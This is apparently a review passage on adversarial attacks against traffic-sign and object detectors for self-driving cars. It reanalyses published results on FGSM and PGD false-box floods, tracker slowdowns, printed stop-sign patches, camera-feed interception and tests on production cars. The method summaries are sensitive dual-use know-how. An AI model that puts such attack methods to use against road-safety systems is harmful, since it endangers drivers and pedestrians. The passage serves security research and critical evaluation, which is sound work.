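*Phantom Sponges* and the later attack Overload exploit this. Gu and colleagues describe both as adding false boxes while preserving the real detections, and the published slowdowns reach a factor of ten. These attacks need a different loss from the one Nader and colleagues used, because raising the full loss on pseudo-labels also suppresses real signs. Another attack, SlowTrack, also slows the tracker, the program that follows each object from one image to the next.

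The tenfold slowdown may not carry over to a real car. Gu and colleagues cite EVADE, a test framework whose developers repeated several of these attacks on other hardware, in other model formats and at lower numerical precision. Several attacks lost most of their effect, and the remaining delay was often within what the rest of the system could tolerate. A detector can therefore report dozens of signs that don't exist and still finish on time.

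### Detectors without NMS

Recent detectors increasingly do without NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give one high-scoring candidate per object, and transformer detectors such as RT-DETR output a fixed number of predictions (300 for RT-DETR). Ge and colleagues built a version of YOLOX without NMS in 2021. The change lowered average precision from 47.3% to 46.5% and raised processing time from 11.1 to 13.5 milliseconds, so they left the NMS-free version as an option.

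Removing NMS probably would not protect against isolated false boxes, because NMS does not filter them out. It might help the attacker, because a detector without NMS relies on its scores to suppress duplicates, and the attack changes those scores.

The attack by Yahn and colleagues on twelve transformer detectors supports the first point, at least indirectly. Their version for creating false objects lowered every detector's mAP, from 42–63% on clean images to 1.4–11.3%. One of the twelve, DETA, uses NMS, and its mAP fell to 4.3%, well within the range of the others.

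A low mAP does not prove that the false boxes caused the damage, however. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced the mAP of Deformable DETR, another transformer, from 60.8% to 1.7% by raising the background score of real objects and dragging their boxes into a corner of the image. Yahn and colleagues report mAP rather than box counts, so their figures can't separate the effect of added boxes from that of lost ones. More direct evidence comes from one of their failed attacks, an untargeted attack on DETR that left the main object in a photograph intact but produced many false detections around a distant person at the edge.

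Gu and colleagues did count boxes. For each detector they computed one fixed perturbation on a set of driving images from KITTI and then added it to 593 new ones, with ε = 8 and a threshold of 0.25:

| Detector | Boxes per image, clean | Boxes per image, attacked | Tracker time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 | 9.1 | × 1.25 | × 1.11 |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 | 14.2 | × 1.59 | × 1.24 |
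| RT-DETR | 22.8 | 65.4 | × 2.22 | × 1.22 |

All three detectors reported more boxes, so working without NMS did not protect them. A perturbation computed for a single image has a larger effect, and on YOLO26 it raised the number of boxes from 7 to 40. On six images, YOLOv10 reported an average of 7.5 boxes when the images were clean, 10.5 under attack, and 7.3 to 7.7 with random noise of the same strength. The direction of the changes therefore seems to matter more than their size, although six images is a small sample. Gu and colleagues did not report results for traffic signs separately.

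There is a limit to how many boxes a larger perturbation can add. Raising ε from 16 to 32 increased the number of boxes per image only from 88 to 98 on YOLO26, though it rose from 65 to 238 on YOLOv10. The effect also depends on the scene, as the tracker slowed down most in a crowded street and least in a sparse one. This fits the slope calculation, since a crowded street has more candidates that start just below the threshold. It also suggests that creating a false sign on an empty road is harder than adding one more false object to a busy street.

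The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal because they perform the same calculations whatever the image contains. The attack instead slowed the tracker, which compares every new box with every object it already follows. For RT-DETR, the average number of followed objects rose from 7.8 to 28.8. Multiplied by the number of boxes, the pairs to compare rose from about 180 to 1,900, although the tracker's time only slightly more than doubled. False objects also stay in the tracker's memory for up to 30 images after they were last seen, so a continuing attack keeps the load high. A system that reads signs in each image separately, without a tracker, would avoid this delay.

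At ε = 8, the delay was mostly harmless. With the ByteTrack tracker, no image took longer than 33 milliseconds on the test machine, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin embedded computer. At ε = 32, where a perturbation is much easier to see, YOLOv10 with the same tracker took 6.9 times as long as usual and missed the deadline on 62% of images. With the OC-SORT tracker, it missed the deadline on every image.

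*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction between the detector and the tracker. It also explains that many transformer detectors use a computationally intensive procedure to match predictions with objects, but normally only in training, so false boxes can't slow that procedure down on the road. The survey leaves open whether an attacker could slow such a detector in some other way.

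## What the attacks do to sign detectors in tests

Nader and colleagues, at Ain Shams University in Cairo and Siemens EDA, provide the clearest measurement of false sign detections. They ran FGSM and its iterative form against their YOLOX speed-sign detector. FGSM's single step mostly made the detector miss real signs, while the iterative form's repeated steps made it report many signs that did not exist. Tests on other detectors also found serious damage, but none measured as many false detections.

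### Speed-limit signs on YOLOX

Nader and colleagues trained separate versions of the small YOLOX on real street photographs, on images from the open-source driving simulator CARLA, and on a mixture of both. They tested each version on 803 unseen real images, 304 unseen simulated ones, and all 1,107 together. Each detector's own clean output is treated as the ground truth, so precision and recall are both 1 without an attack. A box counts as correct if it has the original label, an IoU of at least 0.75 and a confidence of at least 0.8.

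| Test images | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | FGSM | 0.3416 | 0.1899 |
| Real | Iterative FGSM | 0.0030 | 0.0839 |
| CARLA | FGSM | 0.7317 | 0.8604 |
| CARLA | Iterative FGSM | 0.0253 | 0.4123 |
| Mixed | FGSM | 0.5619 | 0.5065 |
| Mixed | Iterative FGSM | 0.0114 | 0.2293 |

Repeating the step roughly halved recall but cut precision by a factor of 29 on CARLA images and more than 100 on real ones. The detector must have reported many wrong boxes, because missed signs alone can't cause such a drop in precision.

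### How many boxes the detector reported

Nader and colleagues do not give box counts, but the ratio of the two measures does. If $R$ is the number of right boxes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R}{\text{boxes under attack}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{R}{\text{boxes on clean images}},$$

and dividing the second by the first cancels $R$:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{boxes under attack}}{\text{boxes on clean images}}.$$

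For FGSM on real images this is 0.1899 / 0.3416 = 0.56, so the detector reported 56 boxes for every 100 it had reported before. Recall gives the number of right boxes among them, 19, and the other 37 are wrong. The same calculation for each row gives these figures:

| Test images | Attack | Boxes per 100 original boxes | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | FGSM | 56 | 19 | 37 |
| Real | Iterative FGSM | about 2,800 | 8 | about 2,790 |
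| CARLA | FGSM | 118 | 86 | 32 |
| CARLA | Iterative FGSM | about 1,630 | 41 | about 1,590 |
| Mixed | FGSM | 90 | 51 | 39 |
| Mixed | Iterative FGSM | about 2,010 | 23 | about 1,990 |

On real images, the detector lost 81 of every 100 original boxes under the single-step attack and reported 37 wrong ones. Some of the wrong boxes may be lost signs labelled with the wrong speed limit. Even if all of them are, 44 signs have no box, so the attack mainly erased signs. On CARLA images, the detector lost only 14 boxes and reported 32 wrong ones, at least 18 of which can't be replacements for lost signs.

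Under the iterative attack, the detector reported about 28 boxes for every original one on real images and about 16 on CARLA images. If each real image contained one sign, 28 boxes would be only 0.3% of YOLOX's 8,400 candidates, but about one reported box in 333 would be right. The difference between the one-step and iterative attacks is consistent with background scores starting near zero and needing several steps to reach the threshold.

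The calculation assumes that precision and recall use the same number of correct boxes. Nader and colleagues count matching reported boxes for precision and matching original boxes for recall, so the two numbers would differ if two reported boxes matched one original. However, two boxes that each have an IoU of at least 0.75 with the same original have an IoU of at least 0.5 with each other. NMS with a limit below 0.5, such as the 0.45 in Megvii's demonstration command, would delete one of them, so the counts would agree.

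The paper is less clear about how it applies the confidence threshold. According to the text, the threshold rejects all detections below 0.8, but the formula applies it only to correct boxes. If the total includes other boxes that score below 0.8, a car with that threshold would ignore some of the 28 boxes counted per sign. The threshold also affects how many signs seem to disappear. A sign whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.7 counts as lost in this test, but a car with a threshold of 0.25 would still detect it.

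The results also don't explain why a single step did so much more damage on real images than on simulated ones. Signs look more alike in a simulator than on real roads, so the detector might recognise simulated signs with more certainty. But Nader and colleagues used a different detector for each set of images, which could also account for the difference. Separate results for real and simulated images from the mixed detector would help to settle this, but Nader and colleagues report only the combined figures.

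### The missing attack settings

Nader and colleagues do not state what ε they used in their tests or how many steps the iterative attack took. They give values of ε, from 0 to 5, only for the images they used to train their defence. If the tests used the same range, the single-step attack changed each pixel by at most 5 levels out of 255.

Five steps of 5 levels each, with no limit on the total change, could move some pixels by 25 levels. A single step of 25 levels would have controlled for the larger perturbation. Random noise of the same size would also have helped show how much of the damage any disturbance of the images would cause.

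The printed formula has a minus sign and lacks the sign function. With ε = 5 and the illustrative gradient of 0.000001 per pixel value, it would move a pixel by 0.000005 levels, far too little for an 8-bit image to record, so the program presumably ran ordinary FGSM.

These gaps do not cast doubt on the flood of false detections, because a precision of 0.003 is a large effect under any plausible settings. But because of them, we cannot tell from this test how small a perturbation is enough to cause the flood.

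### Stop signs on YOLOv8

Chen and colleagues reduced YOLOv8 to a single class, stop signs, and attacked it in several ways. Gaussian noise adds a random value to each pixel. Auto-PGD is a form of PGD that adapts its step size as it runs. RP2 ("robust physical perturbations") computes a pattern that covers only the surface of the sign. A box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5, hence the 50 in mAP50. The last column again divides recall by precision.

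| Attack | mAP50 | Precision | Recall | Boxes per 100 signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.49% | 95.86% | 63.06% | 66 |
| FGSM | 72.65% | 89.74% | 61.04% | 68 |
| RP2 | 88.97% | 98.67% | 83.77% | 85 |
| Auto-PGD | 95.09% | 99.00% | 89.34% | 90 |

FGSM made the detector miss 39 of every 100 stop signs but added only about 7 wrong boxes. This single-step attack also mainly caused missed detections on real images in the YOLOX test.

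The ranking of the attacks is strange. Random noise, which doesn't use the gradient, lowered mAP50 the most, while Auto-PGD, normally much stronger than FGSM, left it at 95.09%. Versions of the detector that Chen and colleagues later retrained scored about 99.4% on clean images, so Auto-PGD may have lowered the original's score by only a few points.

An iterative attack that searches well should never do worse than FGSM under the same limit ε. Every image that FGSM can produce lies within ε of the original, so the iterative attack may produce it too. It can take the full FGSM step first, continue from there and keep the best result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore treats a one-step attack that beats an iterative one as a warning sign, and says the iterative search has probably become stuck at a poor solution.

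That paper deals with defences that make gradients useless to an attacker, often without stopping stronger attacks. The YOLOv8 detector in this test had no defence, so the more likely fault lies in how the attack was set up. Three kinds of error could produce the observed ranking:

- **Unequal limits.** Chen and colleagues do not state ε for either attack. If Auto-PGD had a smaller limit than FGSM, the comparison says little about the methods.
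- **The wrong loss.** An attack can raise a loss without removing any boxes, for example by shifting boxes by a few pixels. At an IoU minimum of 0.5, such boxes still count as right.
- **A failed search.** Steps that are too large can overshoot repeatedly, and an error in the program can give a gradient that doesn't lead to lower scores.

Noise within the same limit as an FGSM perturbation should affect a detector far less. Chen and colleagues do not state the variance of their noise, but judging by its effect, it was probably much stronger than the FGSM perturbation.

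They suggest instead that Auto-PGD has little effect in a task with only one class. A detector with one class can't confuse a stop sign with another sign, so it has one fewer way to fail. But FGSM and the noise were limited in the same way and still made the detector miss more than a third of the signs.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked Supercombo, the network that estimates the distance to the car ahead in comma.ai's driver-assistance system, OpenPilot. The attacks changed only the part of the image that contained that car. When the car was within 20 metres, Auto-PGD again caused the largest average error (34.45 metres), followed by FGSM (18.34 metres) and Gaussian noise (0.30 metres). The errors were overestimates, so under FGSM a car 15 metres ahead would appear to be about 33 metres away. Beyond 20 metres, FGSM caused errors of about 4 to 5 metres and Auto-PGD about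 8. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger errors at close range to the fact that a nearby car fills more of the image.

In this experiment, the iterative attack was more effective than the single-step attack, and both were far more effective than noise, as theory predicts. This suggests that the Auto-PGD implementation works in principle and that the problem probably lies in its settings or loss for the stop-sign detector. The 95.09% result is therefore poor evidence that YOLOv8 resists iterative attacks.

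An iterative attack beating a one-step attack would not prove a test sound either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the five usual warning signs, one of which is a one-step attack beating an iterative one, but it still failed against an attack that averaged the gradient over the random noise.

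### A 2026 test with stated limits

Al Islam and El-Wakeel tested the smallest YOLOv8 on frames from a Duckiebot, a small robot car that drives on a model road. They labelled 2,414 frames with signs, traffic lights, vehicles and obstacles, and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. Unlike the other two groups, they state the limits, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 of the pixel range, and the settings of PGD, ten steps of 0.01. At the highest limit they measured:

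| Condition | Precision | Recall | Boxes per 100 objects | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.73 | 0.68 | 93 | 68 | 25 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 121 | 46 | 75 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 0.15 | 68 | 15 | 53 |

The box counts are approximate, especially if the published values are averages over classes, but they still differ from those for YOLOX. Here the single-step attack tripled the number of wrong boxes, while PGD, the repeated attack, left fewer boxes than on clean images. PGD was the stronger attack, as expected, but it made the detector miss real objects more than it made it report false ones.

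In an example frame, the detector found two vehicles and a traffic light before any attack. PGD added false boxes at low perturbation limits and made the detector miss several vehicles and lights at higher ones. FGSM gradually lowered the scores and caused missed vehicles at the higher limits. At the middle limit, PGD often made the detector classify stop signs, traffic lights and intersection signs as "vehicle" or background.

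This counts against the expectation that YOLOv8 should be at least as easy to fill with false boxes as YOLOX. However, Al Islam and El-Wakeel raised the full training loss, including two terms for box position, whereas Nader and colleagues set the position term to zero. The position terms may have used up part of the perturbation. The confidence threshold, which Al Islam and El-Wakeel don't state, could also matter. Ultralytics' evaluation program normally reports precision and recall at the threshold that best balances the two, which can exclude many low-confidence false boxes.

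Al Islam and El-Wakeel equate the limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 with 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. But 0.04 × 255 is 10.2, so the true limit in the strongest test was either 8 levels or about 10.

### Other detectors and other attacks

Results for YOLOv5 on signs exist only as single examples. Jain (2023), in *Adversarial Attack on YOLOv5 for Traffic and Road Sign Detection*, trained the detector on a dataset of 10,000 images with 29 classes of sign and tried seven attacks, each illustrated on a different image. Three of them belong to the gradient-sign family:

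| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Traffic signal, 60% | Nothing |
| Iterative FGSM | Keep right, 83% | Stop sign, 88% |
| PGD | Turn right ahead, 93% | Nothing |

Of the other four, two made the detector report nothing, and two changed the speed limit to 50 mph, one from 20 km/h and the other from 30 km/h. One of these attacks altered a single pixel. The examples show that such failures are possible and that a wrong label can score higher than the right one had. They can't show which attack is stronger, because each used a different image. Jain writes that errors increase with the size of the perturbation but gives no error rates and no ε.

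*Adversarial Attacks on Faster R-CNN Model for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which used the ApolloScape dataset of high-resolution street scenes, is more consistent with the YOLOX result. It found that FGSM had a limited effect, while PGD had a severe one and also increased false detections. Because Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector and the study covered driving scenes in general, the finding supports the direction of the effect but not its size for signs.

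In the broadest comparison of YOLO versions, *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025) tested models from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, with changes to each pixel limited to between 0.01 and 0.1 of the pixel range. YOLOX lost the least mAP, and its largest version did best. They suggest that YOLOX's rule for matching candidates to objects may be the main reason, since later YOLO models share its other innovations but are less robust.

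YOLOX's robustness in this test seems to conflict with its collapse on speed signs, but the attackers had different knowledge. Apostolidis and Papakostas attacked without access to the models' weights, and a detector can do well in such a test simply because the perturbation doesn't suit it. Nader and colleagues computed their perturbations on the detector they attacked, and its precision fell almost to zero. High robustness in the first kind of test is therefore weak evidence of robustness in the second. The tests also differed in that Nader and colleagues used the small version of YOLOX and a narrow set of signs.

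Apostolidis and Papakostas also sorted the objects by size. In YOLOX, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, FGSM did the most damage to small objects (those with an area below 32 × 32 pixels, such as a sign 20 pixels wide). Under PGD, medium-sized objects suffered most in YOLOX, YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLO11. Distant signs may therefore be more vulnerable than the average object to FGSM's single step, but the size groups cover objects of all kinds, not signs in particular.

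Their PGD settings limit what the comparison with FGSM can show. The step size was 0.1, at least as large as every ε they tested. When ε is 0.05 or less, a single step can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the attack jumps between the extremes and can't settle on values in between. This loses much of the advantage of taking small steps.

Tests of the newest detectors mostly use attacks other than gradient-sign ones. *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2026) compared YOLO11 with the transformer RT-DETR on images that contain printed adversarial patches. RT-DETR kept more correct detections (1,417 to YOLO11's 1,052) but also mislabelled more objects (406 to 123). Results for patches don't predict the effect of a faint perturbation across the whole image, and the objects were not specifically signs.

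### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The tests differ in almost every setting that affects the result:

| Test | Boxes taken as truth | Limit ε | Iterative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nader and colleagues | Detector's own output | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues | Labelled signs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Al Islam and El-Wakeel | Labelled objects | 0.01 to 0.04 | 10 |
| Apostolidis and Papakostas | Labelled objects | 0.01 to 0.1 | At most 10 |

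The choice of ground truth affects the scores before any attack. The YOLOX detectors started at 1 on both measures by definition, but the Duckiebot detector started at 0.73 and 0.68, so part of its low score under attack is not due to the attack. Comparing each detector's drop from its own baseline removes some of this difference, but not the effect of stricter matching. For example, a box with the right label and an IoU of 0.6 counts as correct in the stop-sign test but not in the speed-sign test.

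Even a stated ε can be misleading. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks use ε for the limit on the total change and others for the limit on each step. Another attack, run with ε = 5, changed pixels by up to 7 levels. They conclude that fair comparisons between published attacks are almost impossible without a shared benchmark.

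Small samples add to the uncertainty, but few papers report by how much. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which hides camouflage in 3D scene models, is an exception. In one of its stop-sign tests, the attack succeeded in 59 of 123 views on YOLOv3 (48%, 95% confidence interval 39% to 57%) and in 58% on YOLOv8 (49% to 67%), so the ten-point difference between the detectors could be chance. Sampling error matters less for the YOLOX test. If its 803 real images contained about 800 signs, the recall of 0.19 under FGSM would be uncertain by only about 0.03, so the missing settings are the bigger problem.

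Success rates are even harder to compare because authors define success differently. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 37.4% for sign and light recognition without its defence. That rate can't be compared with a recall of 19% or an mAP of 73%. Winter and colleagues review one attack that counts as successful if the detector gives the object the attacker's label at an IoU above 0.3. Another counts as successful if the detector no longer detects the object, judged at an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies with the detector.

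A common measure such as mAP avoids definitions specific to one paper, but it combines different kinds of failure in one score. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in detectors, calls it a poor proxy for how often objects disappear. Winter and colleagues propose two additional measures. One is average precision with all classes merged, which ignores labels and measures only whether the detector finds objects. The other is the share of true objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. If an attack turns every "50" into an "80" without moving the boxes, the first measure stays the same and the second falls.

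Neither measure captures a flood of false boxes well. The first barely changes if the false boxes score lower than the correct ones, and the second ignores false boxes away from real signs. Counting errors directly would avoid both problems. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks radar-image detectors, reports the number of false boxes per image and the share of objects missed. For signs, those two numbers, measured at the car's own confidence threshold, would distinguish an attack that hides a speed limit from one that adds 27 false ones.

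## Whether such a perturbation can reach a car's camera

To use FGSM, an attacker must be able to set all 1,228,800 of the detector's input values. Researchers who test it alter the image before the detector receives it. In a moving car, those values exist only briefly, on their way from the camera to the detector. An attacker could tamper with them there, which preserves the perturbation exactly but requires access to the car. The attacker could instead change what the camera sees, using only a printed sign, a sticker or a lamp, but a perturbation of a few levels is unlikely to survive capture by the camera.

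### Intercepting the camera feed

A car's software often resizes and processes the camera image before the detector gets it. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) point out in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* that to alter the final input, an attacker would have to break into the operating system and run code there. They demonstrated an attack that avoids this by placing a device between a USB camera and the computer that runs the detector. The device receives each image, adds a perturbation and passes the result on as if it were the camera. Because it changes pixel values directly, the viewing angle doesn't matter.

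The attacker still has to reach the cable and needs the detector's weights to compute the perturbation. Wu and colleagues used PGD to compute one pattern from a set of images, and the device can add that pattern to every frame. The attack increases the sum of objectness times class score over all candidates, and one version also shrinks the boxes. The step size falls by a fixed percentage after each pass, which reduces the overshooting caused by a constant step size. With a constant step size, the false boxes kept jumping to new positions, but this was not visible in mAP, which stayed at zero.

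They measured the effect on 30 seconds of CARLA simulator video from each of seven maps, with ε = 8. After 100 passes over images from one map, the pattern produced an average of 346 boxes per image on that map and 25 to 100 on the other six. A pattern computed with the loss from *TOG* and a fixed step size left only 0.7 to 3.2 boxes per image. The two attacks differ in both loss and step size, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

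Neither the simulator video nor the USB demonstration is a test on a production car. Someone with access to the camera feed could also paste in a clear picture of a speed-limit sign, without knowing the detector's weights. A faint perturbation is mainly useful if a person or program checks the images. Wu and colleagues also point out that a manufacturer could build the perturbation into the camera, so nobody would need to reach the cable in a finished car.

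### What printing does to a perturbation

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) assumes a weaker attacker, who can't get into the car's network and doesn't know its model, but can alter a roadside sign. If the sign is 40 pixels wide, this attacker controls only 1,600 of the image's 409,600 pixels, or one in 256. If all gradient values had the same size, FGSM with the same ε would have only 1/256 as much effect on the sign alone as on the whole image. The sign's own pixels probably influence its score more than most others do, so the actual reduction is smaller. Even so, attackers who print their perturbations usually make changes large enough to see.

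Distance can also remove parts of the perturbation. Suppose the attacker computes a perturbation for a sign 40 pixels wide, and in one block of two by two pixels the changes are +4, −4, −4 and +4. At twice the distance, the sign is 20 pixels wide and a single camera pixel covers the whole block. It records the average change, which is zero. Printers add further errors, since they can't produce every colour and don't reproduce the others exactly.

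Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images in 2016, and many of the prints still fooled a classifier. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* notes, however, that the researchers did not vary the distance or the angle. In 2017, Lu and colleagues tested printed stop signs on detectors and concluded that there was "no need to worry" about such attacks on autonomous vehicles. According to Wu and colleagues, the signs were misread only within half a metre of the camera and from particular angles. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances as the car approaches, so a perturbation that works at only one distance poses little threat.

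Later that year, Lu and colleagues produced stop signs that Faster R-CNN did miss. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected to this result too, saying that the changes were very large and that the signs had so little contrast with the background that even people had trouble seeing them.

### Expectation over transformation

The replies to Lu and colleagues computed one perturbation for many views at once. This technique, expectation over transformation, came from Athalye and colleagues, who had developed it for classifiers. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the attacker looks for an altered sign $s'$ that minimises

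$$\mathbb{E}_{b,\,t}\big[L(M_t(b, s'),\, y')\big] + c\,\lVert s' - s\rVert^2.$$

Here $s$ is the original sign, $b$ is a background image, and $t$ is a random transformation, such as a shift, rotation or change of size. $M_t$ applies the transformation to the sign and pastes it into the background. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over backgrounds and transformations, $y'$ is the output the attacker wants, and $c$ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible changes.

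One step of the attack runs as follows:

1. **Views.** Draw several backgrounds and transformations at random and paste the current sign into each scene.
2. **Gradients.** For each scene, calculate the gradient of the loss and trace it back through the transformation to the sign.
3. **Average.** Average these gradients and change the sign accordingly.

Iterative targeted FGSM needs only a small change to do the same. It takes the sign of the average gradient over $n$ views:

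$$s_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{s,\varepsilon}\Big\{s_k - \alpha \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_{s} L\big(M_{t_j}(b_j, s_k),\, y'\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

Suppose that brightening one patch of the sign by one level lowers the loss by 0.06 at 5 metres but raises it by 0.04 at 15 metres and by 0.05 at 30 metres. An attack computed only at 5 metres would brighten the patch. Brightening raises the average loss over the three distances by 0.01, so the new attack darkens the patch. This makes the attack weaker at 5 metres but stronger further away.

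Chen and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent, with the penalty $c$ instead of a fixed ε. They attacked Faster R-CNN by changing how it classified all its proposed regions together, and altered only the red part of the stop sign so that people could still read the white letters.

They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. One sign, meant to be read as a person, succeeded in 87% of the positions. With $c$ doubled, which made the changes less conspicuous, success fell to 13%. They used different printers for the two versions, which may explain part of the gap.

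The attacker designs the perturbation only for the kinds of view they simulate. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion from viewing a sign at an angle, and at 60 degrees, the steepest angle they tested, Faster R-CNN still recognised all three of their more conspicuous designs as stop signs.

### Stop signs that detectors missed

Chen and colleagues then drove toward the signs in a car park at 8 to 24 km/h, filming with a phone behind the windscreen, and ran Faster R-CNN on the video. An ordinary stop sign stood next to each altered one, and the detector found it in every frame. The altered signs gave these results:

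| Intended reading | Frames | "Stop sign" | Something else | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This counters the claim that printed perturbations can't keep working as the distance changes. The attack was much better at preventing the correct label than at producing the chosen one. Relabelling attacks on stored images also often produced a wrong label other than the intended one.

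Eykholt and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 in the same year. They minimised the highest stop-sign probability among all the boxes in the image, so each step targeted the box most likely to be detected as a stop sign. They also simulated changes in position and rotation, and added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. The smoother patterns worked from further away, as the averaging example would suggest.

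They filmed from about 9 metres until the sign left the picture. Indoors, YOLOv2 missed the stop sign in 85.6% of frames when a poster covered it and in 85.0% when it had two rectangular stickers on it. Outdoors, the figures fell to 72.5% for the poster and 63.5% for the stickers. The stickers worked especially badly once part of the sign was outside the picture, possibly because less of the pattern was visible.

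Jia and colleagues blurred the simulated views and changed their resolution to imitate a car's camera. They trained YOLOv5 on 50 classes of Chinese signs and tested four kinds of attack from a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h, within 30 metres of the sign. The detector missed an altered "40" sign in 96% of frames. A second version, designed to be given any wrong label, succeeded in 90% of frames, and a third, designed to be read as "60", succeeded in 93%.

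### Printed patterns that detectors read as signs

The fourth attack was a physical version of the spurious box. Jia and colleagues started from a blank image and computed a pattern that YOLOv5 would detect as a "5" speed-limit sign. The pattern worked in 60% of frames in the driving test. In their more detailed daytime tests, it worked well at 10 to 15 metres but almost always failed beyond 25 metres.

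Eykholt and colleagues had earlier made stickers that YOLOv2 detected as stop signs. Their attack first raised a box's objectness to 0.2 and then its probability for "stop sign". The detector's threshold for the product of these two values was 0.1, so a class probability of 0.5 was then enough. The researchers put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 3 metres. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The results varied with the size of the stickers, their surroundings and the camera's movement. The researchers attribute this to having simulated fewer views than for the hiding attack.

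A false sign doesn't have to look suspicious. In 2018, Sitawarin and colleagues altered logos and other harmless pictures so that a sign classifier classified them as traffic signs. Chen and colleagues suggest their method could extend this to detectors, using patterns on a street light or rubbish bin that passers-by would take for artwork.

These attacks produce one false sign detection where the attacker has put a pattern. They don't reproduce the many boxes seen with iterative FGSM, which depends on changing the whole image, including the road and sky. Among the attacks described here, only intercepting the camera feed gives the attacker that much control.

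### Models the attacker has never seen

Carmakers don't publish the weights of their sign-recognition systems, so an attacker normally has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. Jia and colleagues tested their YOLOv5 patterns on four other detectors trained on the same signs. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack worked:

| Detector | Hide the "40" | Any wrong label | Read "40" as "60" | False "5" sign |
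|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 100% | 59% | 55% |
| SSD | 95% | 100% | 46% | 28% |
| RetinaNet | 71% | 52% | 2% | 12% |
| CenterNet | 98% | 48% | 0% | 20% |

According to Jia and colleagues, the pattern arises because an attack can hide a sign just by destroying the features that detectors look for, but to create a particular sign it must imitate that sign's features well enough to fool a model it was not computed on. This agrees with the earlier finding on classifiers that repeated steps toward a chosen class transferred worst.

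Other studies found much weaker transfer. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted stop sign, and each detector found the sign in at least 12. Results for the "person" sign varied more. One detector recognised it as a stop sign in only one photograph, while another did so in every photograph. The posters of Eykholt and colleagues fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors, about as often as they fooled YOLOv2, but in only 40.2% outdoors. The success rate of their stickers fell to 18.9% outdoors.

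Transfer rates also depend on which detectors are tested. The hiding attack of Jia and colleagues worked in 90% of frames on average across the four detectors in the table. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack for stop signs and tested it on six other detectors, where it averaged 36%. A high transfer rate in one paper is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on an unknown model in a car.

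### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first success against a commercial system in 2019. Its printed speed-limit signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the car's sign recognition in real driving. Jia and colleagues later tested two of their altered "40" signs on an unnamed 2021 car, one meant to hide the sign and the other to give it any wrong label. The car did not display the limit in either case. Jia's team did not try the false "5" or the "60" on it.

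Wang and colleagues ran a broader test on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, those of Eykholt, Jia, Zhao and their colleagues, because none had public code. They computed each attack on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested all 30 combinations of attack, detector and car-sign pair three times each, driving at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park.

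| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks worked in 6.7% of combinations overall, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Map data can't explain the failures, because no map would show signs put up temporarily on a car park roof.

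Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, a higher success rate than expected from the transfer rates in the original papers. None of the six combinations affected that car's reading of speed limits, so a car vulnerable to attacks on one sign is not necessarily vulnerable to attacks on another.

Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about once in 20 tries. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make it unlikely that these attacks usually work. The earlier successes don't contradict this, since each involved a single car, and Jia and colleagues told Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on their own car only once.

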